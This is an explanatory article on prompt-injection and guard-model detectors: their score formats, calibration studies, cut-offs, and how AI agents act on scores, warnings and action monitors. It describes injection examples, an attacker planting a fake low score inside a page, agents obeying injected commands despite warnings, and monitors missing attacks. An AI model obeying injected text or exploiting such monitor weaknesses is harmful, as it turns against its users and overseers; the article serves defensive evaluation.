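FlexGuard rates how harmful a text is, which is of limited use against prompt injection because an injected instruction can look harmless, such as a polite request to forward ten invoices. Products that look for injections report a match, a likelihood, a confidence or a yes or no. Several of these outputs look like probabilities, but they rarely behave like probabilities in the detectors that researchers have tested.

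### What five products report

In June 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) released an interface for checking single steps of an AI agent's work. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), the interface only reports what it detects, and the customer decides whether to block, pass, retry or log. It scores a text separately for jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage (an attempt to make a model reveal its hidden instructions). Each score takes one of six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0.

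AWS's *Score definitions* explains that Amazon's "severity score" reflects how strongly the content matches the description of an attack, and adds that it does not show how sure the model is. The score doesn't measure harm either, so a clumsy "ignore your instructions" could score 1.0 and be harmless in practice. Only the filter for personal data returns a confidence score. The severity score has six possible values, which allow only five cut-offs, so it is really a set of numbered tiers.

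Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a much finer scale, from 1 to 99, on which a lower score means an injection is more likely. Cloudflare, which filters traffic to websites, divides the scale into high (1–19), moderate (20–49) and low (50–99) likelihood of injection. A program written for the opposite order would block ordinary prompts and let the likeliest injections through.

Most of its sample rules use cutoffs that don't match these bands. Two block prompts that score below 20, which is a band edge. A third makes the sender pass an extra check if the prompt scores below 40. The other two block prompts that score below 30 if the sender is probably a bot, or below 40 if the prompt also contains personal data. A customer who saw only the word "moderate" instead of the score couldn't write any of the last three rules.

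Requiring a second signal reduces false alarms but can let most attacks through. Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tried a similar combination on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*. A language model alone flagged 419 attacks and 57 harmless messages. When one of four fixed text patterns also had to match, the totals fell to 130 attacks and 23 harmless messages.

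Cloudflare advises customers to start by logging prompts that score below a moderate threshold, such as 40. It suggests lowering the threshold if they find false alarms, raising it if attacks get through, and switching to blocking once they are confident. But a log of prompts below 40 won't include an attack that scored 60. To find such attacks, a customer would need to read a random sample of the other prompts or send known attacks through the detector.

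The other three products work as follows:

- Prompt Shields, from Microsoft, returns true or false for the user's prompt and for each attached document. The customer has no threshold to adjust, but can see which document caused the problem.
- Model Armor, from Google, reports low, medium or high confidence. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the customer chooses the lowest level that counts as a detection. If the customer leaves this unspecified, Google Cloud applies the strictest setting, which counts all three.
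- OpenAI's Guardrails checks the actions an agent is about to take and the data its tools return. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes an output with a confidence from 0 to 1, a yes-or-no flag and a sentence about what the agent is doing. The customer has to set the threshold, which is 0.7 in the example.

| Product | Output | Stated meaning | Places for a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Six values from 0 to 1 | Strength of match | 5 |
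| Cloudflare | 1 to 99 | Likelihood, in three bands | 98 |
| Prompt Shields | True or false | Attack detected | None |
| Model Armor | Low, medium, high | Confidence | 3 |
| OpenAI Guardrails | 0 to 1, with a flag | Confidence | Anywhere, in principle |

A yes-or-no result can be given a severity tier after detection. When Prompt Shields blocks a jailbreak, Microsoft shows a security alert of "medium" severity. The detector returned only "true", so the tier presumably reflects the type of alert and not the particular message.

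The last row says "in principle" because a language model that writes down its own confidence may use only a few round numbers. OpenAI tested several of its 2025 models on 500 misdirected agent actions and 500 normal ones, all synthetic. The smallest, GPT-4.1-nano, ranked a random misdirected action above a random normal one 94% of the time, but it caught none of the misdirected actions when false alarms were limited to 1%. That limit allows five false alarms among 500 normal actions, so more than five normal actions must have received the model's highest score, and no stricter cut-off was available. The default model, GPT-4.1-mini, caught 98.6% under the same limit.

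### One message in two formats

Suppose a customer asks a bookshop's chatbot for a story in which a captain tells a robot to forget its orders and read out its secret instructions. Cloudflare's detector gives the request a 32. Amazon's gives it 0.4 for prompt injection, 0.6 for prompt leakage and 0 for jailbreaking. (The scores are invented.)

| Policy the bookshop might want | With the Cloudflare score | With the Amazon scores |
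|---|---|---|
| Block this request but allow slightly less suspicious ones | Yes, by blocking below 33 | Only if those get a lower value on the scale |
| Challenge this request and block slightly more suspicious ones | Yes, with cut-offs at 32 and 40 | Only if those get a higher value |
| Treat leakage more strictly than injection | No, there is one score for both | Yes, with a separate cut-off for each |
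| Block if the chance of an attack is above 17% | Not without the shop's own data | Not without the shop's own data |

The third policy works only if the detector can tell one type of attack from another. In the test by Gosmar and Dahl, the language model flagged 44 of 50 messages in which the sender posed as someone else, but it put only 8 of the 50 in the right category. It labelled most of the others as prompt injection. A company with a lenient cut-off for one type may therefore let through attacks of another type.

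The fourth policy uses a threshold of 0.17, which applies when a false alarm costs 20 and a miss costs 100. The bookshop cannot compare a score of 32 or 0.4 with that threshold until it has labelled a sample of its own messages and worked out what share at each score were attacks. This is easier with the coarser, six-value scale. If 600 labelled messages were spread evenly, each of its values would have 100 of them, but each of Cloudflare's 99 values would have only about six. The shop could group neighbouring Cloudflare scores or fit a curve to them, though grouping loses some of the detail.

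Whichever product it buys, the bookshop should be careful about displaying the result, because fine scores shown to outsiders can also inform attackers.

### The first measurements

Some guard models are free to download, so researchers can test whether their scores are probabilities. Before such a model answers "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a raw value for each word. If the values are 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the model's probability for "unsafe" is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88.

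*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu et al., 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on chatbots' responses, for MD-Judge. Several models gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another, so a customer can't assume that a published average applies to its own traffic.

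On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues present as a reason to doubt its reliability. Most of this calibration error can't come from overconfident mistakes, although they elsewhere describe guard models as overconfident. With an F1 of 92.8%, at most about 13% of the labels can be wrong, so even if WildGuard had been completely certain of every mistake, those mistakes would have added only about 13 points to the ECE. If the figures follow the standard definitions, the remaining 21 points or more must come from prompts that WildGuard labelled correctly but with too little confidence. A company that blocked only prompts scoring above 0.9 would probably have let through many jailbreaks that WildGuard had labelled correctly.

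### Two ways to adjust the scores

Temperature scaling divides the raw values by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 2, the values 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which helps if the model is overconfident, and a T below 1 does the opposite. Researchers choose T by testing different values on labelled examples.

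Contextual calibration corrects a model's bias without labeled data. It gives the model an empty message, treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias, and removes that bias from other scores. For example, the first Llama Guard, from Meta, gives a blank space a 75.5% probability of being safe. Suppose it gives a real message 60% for "safe" and 40% for "unsafe". Dividing by the blank's probabilities gives 0.60/0.755 = 0.79 and 0.40/0.245 = 1.63. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 33% and 67%, so the verdict changes to "unsafe".

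Liu and colleagues chose T on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. The average ECEs on prompts, in per cent, were:

| Guard model | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 |
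| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 |

Most of the gains are small, and contextual calibration made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard correctly gives a blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, but the method treats this as a bias and multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 to correct it. A message with a 2% probability of being unsafe ends up at 80%.

On responses, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of eight of the nine models, while contextual calibration raised it for seven. With two labels, neither method changes the order in which a guard model ranks messages, so neither can help the model separate attacks from harmless text, though they can make its scores easier to interpret.

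### Newer guard models

Later guard models are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on seven benchmarks. The average ECE was 12.7% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard, both from 2025. Two models from 2024 did better, Llama Guard 3 with 9.5% and WildGuard with 10.9%. These figures can't be compared with the earlier ones because the benchmarks differ. WildGuard's average, for example, was 14.4% on Liu's prompts.

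Average ECE also understates Llama Guard 4's problem. On log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, it scored 1.69, compared with 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. An attack that the model scores at 0.01 adds 4.6 to the total before averaging, and one that it scores at 0.000001 adds 13.8.

LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built themselves, had the lowest ECE, 8.75%. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It then converts the difference between the two results, on a logarithmic scale, into the probability. This conversion treats safe and unsafe texts as equally common. To correct for the base rate, a company that expects one unsafe text in 10,000 would have to subtract about 9.2 from the difference before converting it.

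Two other projects tried to improve calibration through training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to respond to a text's meaning rather than its exact wording. This cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on one benchmark, but their ECE remained above 0.2. *ProbGuard* (2026) trained a model on risk estimates, each derived from 16 generated continuations of the first few words of a chatbot's answer. Its score estimates how likely the chatbot is to produce something unsafe, so a genuine attack can score low if the chatbot resists it well.

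### Calibration of injection detectors

Most of these tests concern harmful content, but Lan and colleagues tested prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 examples. The detectors included two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Jev, a commercial model that its maker trained to give calibrated probabilities. They also asked GPT-5.5, a general model, to write down a probability.

| Detector | ECE, unadjusted | ECE after temperature scaling | Random attack ranked above random harmless text | Attacks missed at a cut-off of 0.5 |
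|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0.801 | 0.607 | 71.4% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 0.821 | 0.571 | 75.7% | 93.2% |
| Jev | 0.541 | – | 87.1% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.221 | 0.269 | 89.7% | 17.1% |

Temperature scaling greatly reduced Prompt Guard's expected calibration error (ECE), but at a threshold of 0.5, each version missed the same attacks as before. The larger version's average score for the attacks it missed rose from 0.01 to 0.29. For GPT-5.5, scaling worsened ECE but improved log loss.

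The ECEs are weak evidence of calibration in ordinary use, because 88.2% of the examples were attacks. A useless detector that scored every text 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.382 on this set, better than the ECEs of Jev and both versions of Prompt Guard. Detectors calibrated to a low rate of attacks will do badly here.

Some of the missed attacks may not be real attacks either. Three-quarters of the examples came from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents. Biswas used the same benchmark but left out several categories, such as requests to recommend a book, because a detector is arguably right to score them low. If Lan and colleagues kept those categories, their reported miss rates are too high.

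With those categories removed, the scores were still misleading. The larger Prompt Guard had a low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062 on a set of documents, about 7% of which contained hidden scams or misinformation. When Biswas calculated the error on the attacks alone, it was 0.907. The overall error was low because so few of the documents contained attacks.

The scores also depended on text that should not have mattered. ProtectAI's detector gave a set of mildly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 inside a document. Length did not cause the drop, since the average was 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding and 0.007 with 600 characters of normal text.

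Biswas then ran the injections on two small language models to see which ones worked. For ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard, missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones. A low score therefore didn't mean an attack was weak, so these scores can't be used to measure severity.

### Good rankings with bad cut-offs

A detector can rank messages well even if its scores are far from true probabilities. Its user then needs to find the right cut-off, which may be far from 0.5. Biswas set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. For the larger Prompt Guard, that cut-off was 0.004, so if scores were rounded to one decimal place, those just above and just below it would both become 0.0.

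Cut-offs also transfer poorly to new material. Biswas used a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a fourth detector and set its cut-off in the same way. It ranked a random document with hidden instructions to change the model's behaviour above a random harmless one 91% of the time. But nearly all its scores were lower on this material, so it missed 80.5% of the attacks at the old cut-off.

False alarm rates can change just as much. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chatbot's internal computations. They set cut-offs to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector, MTK, then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chatbot. Chance could explain rates up to about 9%, because each cut-off was based on only 200 prompts.

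Setting the cut-offs on real prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but MTK then missed most of one family of jailbreaks on the chatbot Llama 2. It caught only 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because nearly all had scores just below the first cut-off. A user with the raw scores could decide whether catching them was worth the extra false alarms. On a six-value scale, these jailbreaks might share a value with many harmless prompts, and the user would have to flag every prompt with that value or none.

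Gosmar and Dahl show how much a simple adjustment can improve detection. Their detector uses a language model to give each message between AI agents a risk score from 0 to 1 for each of five types of attack. It flags the message if the prompt injection score is at least 0.70 or any other score is at least 0.50. With these thresholds, Gemma 4 12B did well, but Qwen3 8B missed more than half the attacks.

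To find out whether Qwen3 failed to recognise attacks or just gave them low numbers, they divided their 1,000 synthetic messages into two parts. On the first, they looked for the multiplier that gave the best F1 when applied to all the thresholds. For Qwen3 it was 0.60, which lowered the thresholds to 0.42 and 0.30. A message with an injection score of 0.5 would now count as an attack. They then tested the new thresholds on the second part:

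| Model and thresholds | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.56 | 39.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, rescaled | 0.80 | 68.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B, original | 0.88 | 85.0% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B, rescaled | 0.89 | 89.5% | 13.9% |

Most of the difference between the models came from how they used the scale. Someone given only Qwen3's original verdicts would have judged it a poor detector and would have had no way to fix it.

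The best multiplier would differ in practice, because about half the test messages were attacks. If one message in 10,000 were an attack, rescaling Qwen3's thresholds would lower its precision from about 0.24% to 0.17%. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because they are based on only 4 and 10 wrongly flagged messages out of 244 harmless ones.

### Which scale to ask a model for

Detectors like this one rely on a number generated by a language model, so the range of the scale could affect the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, including one on toxic language, but none on prompt injection.

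The researchers compared the students' average rating of each item with the models' average. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the two always match and falls if one group rates consistently higher than the other.

| Scale | Agreement between people and models | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
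| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the shortest scale, but this isn't evidence for tiers, because raters could use fractions on every scale. They could answer 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100, so the experiment tested the effect of the range, not of having fewer possible answers. If coarseness explained the result, agreement on the 0–10 scale should have fallen between the other two instead of being the lowest.

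The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–5 for toxic language, 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, and 0–10 for chatbots' open-ended answers. Models didn't always give equivalent ratings on different scales. Agreement between a model's ratings of the same items on the three scales averaged 0.95 for toxic language but only 0.74 for chatbots' answers. Someone who changes a detector's prompt from "rate the risk from 0 to 10" to "from 0 to 100" therefore can't simply multiply the old cut-off by ten.

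Li and colleagues averaged the ratings of six models and those of 12 students, yet on the longest scale the two averages still differed by a mean of 11.5 points. A single model's rating would usually be further from the students' average, so a gap of a few points means little here, as in the SafeAtlas-VL comparisons.

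## How AI agents act on a score, a label or an instruction

Gosmar and Dahl's detector applies its thresholds in ordinary code, so nobody has to interpret the scores before a decision. A company can instead pass the detector's output to the AI agent that is about to use the text, and the agent then has to interpret the output and decide what to do.

### One score, three ways to use it

Suppose the email assistant is checking an invoice and fetches a page from the supplier's website. The detector gives the page a prompt injection score of 0.35, which is a calibrated probability for this kind of traffic.

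If code makes the decision, it compares the score of 0.35 with a threshold before the assistant sees the page. With the earlier costs of 20 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss, the threshold is 0.17, so the code withholds the page.

If the agent reads the score, it receives the page with a note such as "injection score: 0.35". It has to know that a higher number means more danger (on Cloudflare's scale, a lower number does), that the number is a probability and not a severity, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. An agent that treats anything below 0.5 as safe would use this page as normal. The agent also reads the page while it decides, so an attacker could plant a fake note there with a score of 0.00.

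If the assistant reads a warning, software has already turned the score of 0.35 into a label and an instruction, such as "medium risk: treat this text as untrusted". The assistant can then ignore any commands on the page and still take the supplier's phone number, which it couldn't get if the program had withheld the page. Somebody still has to choose the score at which the warning appears, and if they choose 0.5, the assistant gets this page with no warning.

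The value of a warning depends on how often the agent obeys the injection anyway. Suppose an unwarned assistant always obeys, a warned one obeys a share r of the time, and a needless warning costs 2 because it makes the assistant too cautious. For the page at 0.35, the expected costs are:

- Allow without a warning: 0.35 × 100 = 35
- Block: 0.65 × 20 = 13
- Allow with a warning: 0.35 × 100r + 0.65 × 2 = 35r + 1.3

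The warning is better than blocking only if r is below about one third. A company therefore needs to measure how its agent responds to warnings, as well as its detector's accuracy.

### When mistakes cost more

An agent that reads a score should become more careful as the penalty for mistakes rises. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this when they answer questions. In its framework, RiskEval, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. The prompt stated λ, which went up to 100.

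If the model's chance of being right is c, answering earns c − λ(1 − c) points on average. This is at least zero when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least 50% when λ is 1, about 91% when λ is 10, and 99% when λ is 100. The rule for blocking has the same form. The email assistant's losses of 100 and 20 correspond to a λ of 5, so it should use a page only if the chance that the page is harmless is at least 5/6, or 0.83. A page with a score of 0.35 has only a 0.65 chance of being harmless, so the assistant should block it.

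The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba on three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (extremely hard questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). As the penalty rose, the models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. A second prompt telling them to abstain if their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

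Wang and colleagues then applied the rule to each model's stated confidence instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. The table shows results for seven of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Normalized utility is the average number of points divided by 1 + λ, so always abstaining would score 0.

| Model | Average confidence | Utility when the model decides | Utility when code applies the rule |
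|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 0.761 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 0.935 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The rule helped every model, but all ten still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. GPT-5-nano's gain probably came from abstaining on nearly everything, since its average confidence was far below the 0.91 that the rule requires at a penalty of 10. Qwen3-Next was so overconfident that the rule let many wrong answers through. Making the decision in code ensures that the penalty is applied, but it can't correct a model's inaccurate probabilities. On GPQA Diamond, where most of the models were right much more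 often, the rule raised scores by only 0.02 to 0.16, averaged over all penalties.

RiskEval is indirect evidence about detectors. The models were judging their own answers, and a model might respond more strongly to an outside warning about someone else's text than to its own uncertainty. They were also shown the points system but not the threshold, so an agent with the instruction "do not use any page that scores above 0.17" has a much easier task. All ten models date from 2025, and several are small, low-cost versions, so current models may respond better to penalties.

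### What "possible" means to a model

When a model expressed its confidence in words, RiskEval's software used a fixed table to convert them into a number. This conversion is reliable only if every model uses the words in the same way. Similarly, a detector that reports "possible injection" to an agent relies on the agent interpreting the phrase as intended.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to 11 expressions of likelihood, ten times each. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models generally ranked the expressions as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

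A detector's maker might translate a score of 0.35 as "possible" because people take the word to mean roughly that probability. An average model would read "possible" as an even chance. An agent that should block anything more likely than not to be an attack might then block a page it should have allowed.

People also disagree about what "possible" means. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports interpretations that range from 17% to 89%. It also describes experiments in which people read the same expression as a higher probability when the consequences were more severe. A human reviewer might therefore think a "possible" attack on the payroll is more likely than a "possible" attack on a newsletter, even if the detector gave both the same score.

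Models have a related bias, according to earlier work by Belem and colleagues that Petridis and colleagues cite. Models interpret a word such as "likely" as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they believe, and the effect was much larger than in people. An agent that finds a polite request for invoices believable might therefore discount a warning that the request is "likely" to be an attack, and this is most likely to happen when the injection is well disguised.

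Numbers don't need to be translated, but a model can still misread the scale. In preliminary tests, Petridis and colleagues found that models sometimes treated a higher number as a lower probability, so they stated the scale's direction in every prompt. A program that passes risk scores to an agent should also state whether a higher number means higher risk.

The hedges that models write can mislead too. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions and used them to convert the hedges in models' answers into numbers. They tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both older models, on several sets of questions. The numbers predicted which answers were correct better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics.

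The researchers then got better results by learning a value for each expression from how often a model's answers were correct when it used that expression. A company whose detector reports its findings in words could do something similar. If 60 of 200 messages that the detector called "possible injections" turned out to be attacks, "possible" from that detector means about a 30% chance of an attack.

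### Warnings about injected text

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that lets it work without asking a person to approve each action. Anthropic describes two layers of defence. First, a detector scans whatever the agent's tools return, such as files, web pages and command output. If the content looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the detector inserts a warning before the agent reads it. The warning tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. Second, a separate classifier checks each action before the agent carries it out.

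The second layer, a check on the agent's actions, makes a weak warning less dangerous. In the earlier example, an assistant that ignored every warning would have an expected loss of 36.3 for the page scored 0.35. If the check stopped 90% of harmful actions, the expected loss would fall to 3.5 + 1.3 = 4.8, well below the 13 for blocking the page. The benefit would be smaller if injections that fooled the agent also tended to fool the check.

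In August 2026 the software developer Simon Willison, who often writes about prompt injection, discussed test figures for auto mode. He considers auto mode better than constantly asking people for approval, because they stop paying attention, but noted that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. That figure covers auto mode as a whole, so it doesn't measure the effect of the inserted warning alone.

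More direct evidence comes from a test of standing instructions, which are in the prompt whether or not a detector has found anything. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, compared their own system, TAS, with several simple defences. One tells the agent to disregard commands that don't come from the user. Another repeats the user's task after each tool result. The table shows the percentage of attacks hidden in tool results that succeeded:

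| Model | No defence | Standing instruction | Task repeated | TAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 45.50 | 41.50 | 39.75 | 13.95 |
| Qwen2 72B | 23.75 | 26.50 | 21.75 | 17.05 |
| GPT-4o | 62.00 | 61.75 | 64.75 | 45.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.15 | 55.00 | 58.30 | 42.25 |

The standing instruction lowered the average attack success rate only from 48.6% to 46.2%. It helped GPT-5.2, the newest of the four models, most, but attacks on that model still succeeded about 87% as often as with no defence. In the earlier example, a warning had to cut attack success to about a third of the undefended rate before it was better than blocking.

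A detector's warning could work better than a standing instruction because it appears only next to suspicious text, so it gives the agent new information about that text. A standing instruction is the same whether the agent is reading a supplier's price list or an attack. The results are a reason to test warnings before relying on them, but they don't prove that warnings fail, because the agents in this test never received one.

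### Five risk levels, four verdicts

Three systems from 2026 combine named levels with numbers. None of their developers ran the same agent on the same inputs while changing only the format of the detector's output, but some of their results are relevant to choosing a format.

Like the guard in Turan's study, the software in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) checks an agent's actions before they take effect. For each action, it reports a risk level (none, low, medium, high or critical), a verdict (allow, warn, block or review) and a confidence from 0 to 1. Both "allow" and "warn" let the action go ahead. A program can follow the verdict without interpreting the level or the confidence.

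The confidence looks like a continuous score but normally takes one of four values. It is 0.97 if recent actions form a known attack sequence, 0.95 if two separate rule-based checks both find something, 0.80 if only one does and 0.60 if neither does. A software failure gives 0.3 or less. These values rank the strength of the evidence, but they aren't calibrated probabilities. The error rates on Yang's main test imply that at least 91% of the "allow" verdicts were correct, yet an action that triggers neither check gets a confidence of only 0.60. A downstream agent that read this as a 40% chance of danger would be far too cautious.

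On that test of 300 actions, AgentTrust gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time and the right risk level 73.7% of the time. Yang examined the errors of a version with four extra rules. That version got the level wrong 73 times and the verdict wrong 9 times, so at least 64 of the wrong levels came with the right verdict. In about 35 of the level errors, it mixed up "high" and "critical", which both normally lead to a block.

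These results suggest that extra levels do little harm if the system also states what action to take. They become risky when each level triggers a different response. A company that woke an engineer for "critical" actions but not "high" ones would be relying on the distinction that AgentTrust most often gets wrong. Yang also chose the correct levels for the test actions, so other people might disagree with them even more often.

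Yang then had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge every action that the rules had not blocked, and kept the stricter of the two verdicts. The share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but the share of safe actions that received a warning or worse rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. If 1% of actions are dangerous, adding the model would prevent about 5 misses and add about 660 false alarms per 10,000 actions.

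### Two thresholds with a model in between

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks the commands that coding agents send to the operating system. Fixed rules give each command four scores from 0 to 1, based on what it does, which files it touches, whether it matches a known attack pattern and how it is written. The total is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.3 for each of the first three scores and 0.1 for the last. CARE allows a command if its total is below 0.15, denies it if the total is 0.35 or more, and marks it "warn" if the total is in between.

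For example, one command sets a script to run when the current session ends, a trick attackers use to stay on a machine. It scores 0.60 for what it does and 0 for everything else, so its total is 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18, which means "warn". CARE's total is not a probability, unlike the supplier page's 0.35, which meant about one chance in three. In CARE, a total of 0.35 is enough for outright denial.

The simplest version of CARE blocks everything marked "warn", so only the lower threshold affects what it lets through. Liu and colleagues tried several values on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands:

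| Lower threshold | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 96.8% | 23.1% |
| 0.15 | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.20 | 65.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.30 | 35.9% | 1.5% |

Moving the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 would block about an additional 21% of the dangerous commands and the same share of the safe ones. If 1% of commands are dangerous, that means 21 fewer misses and about 2,100 more false alarms in every 10,000 commands. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is unlikely on a test machine but plausible on a server that holds a bank's records. The bank would need the scores, not just the verdicts, to make this change.

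The full version of CARE sends doubtful commands in the middle band to a language model, which receives the scores and evidence and answers "allow" or "deny". Comparing this version with the other comes close to comparing a model that reads a score with code that decides, because both versions treat all other commands the same way.

On the main test, the model corrected three of the six false alarms without letting any more dangerous commands through, but chance could explain a difference of three. It did worse on 600 commands that another language model wrote from attack instructions. With no protection, 74.8% of them ran successfully. Blocking the middle band reduced this to 37.3%, but letting the model decide reduced it only to 52.5%, so 91 more harmful commands ran.

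The model that wrote the attacks and the model that judged them were both Qwen3-Coder-30B, which Liu and colleagues suggest may explain the judge's leniency. A different judge might do better. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of scores from those of tiers, because the judge received both. But it shows that handing borderline cases to a model can undo much of the protection from a fixed rule, even when the model is instructed to deny commands it is unsure about.

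### Levels tied to score ranges

TAS uses a language model to rate each action an agent proposes. The prompt defines four levels by score: low (0 to 0.3), medium (0.3 to 0.6), high (0.6 to 0.85) and critical (0.85 to 1). The model returns a level, a score and a reason. The definitions refer to the impact of an action, so the score is closer to a severity rating than to a probability of attack.

TAS also has fixed rules that assign their own level to each action and convert that level into a cost of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12. The cost rises for actions that send data, reach an outside address or involve personal information. For example, uploading a file without personal information to an internal server is "high" and has a cost of 6 × 1.8 = 10.8. Uploading the same file to an outside server is "critical" and has a cost of 12 × 1.8 × 1.8 ≈ 38.9. TAS then adjusts the cost using the language model's score.

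The agent has a risk budget of 20 for a whole task. Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs, estimates the risk score of the worst 5% and rejects the step if that score exceeds the remaining budget. Because scores, unlike labels, can be added up over several steps, TAS can stop a series of moderately risky actions. But the designers chose the values behind the four levels, and treating "critical" as exactly twice as bad as "high" needs the kind of justification that CVSS scores lack.

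Pan and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 36.68% and a false-negative rate of 3.93% for TAS on AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, with GPT-4o as the agent. The first figure equals 100% minus the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, and the second is the attack success rate, so neither is an error rate of the risk scores. By the same measure, an agent with no defence, which can't raise false alarms, has a false-positive rate of 43.26% because GPT-4o failed many of the tasks.

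The researchers also corrupted 10% of the risk scores to test the effect of errors. The average attack success rate on another benchmark rose only from 45.15% to 45.61%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.63% to 59.37%. Averaging over many samples seems to keep a few bad scores from letting many more attacks through. Pan and colleagues did not repeat the test with the four levels alone, so it is unclear whether the finer scores made TAS more or less robust.
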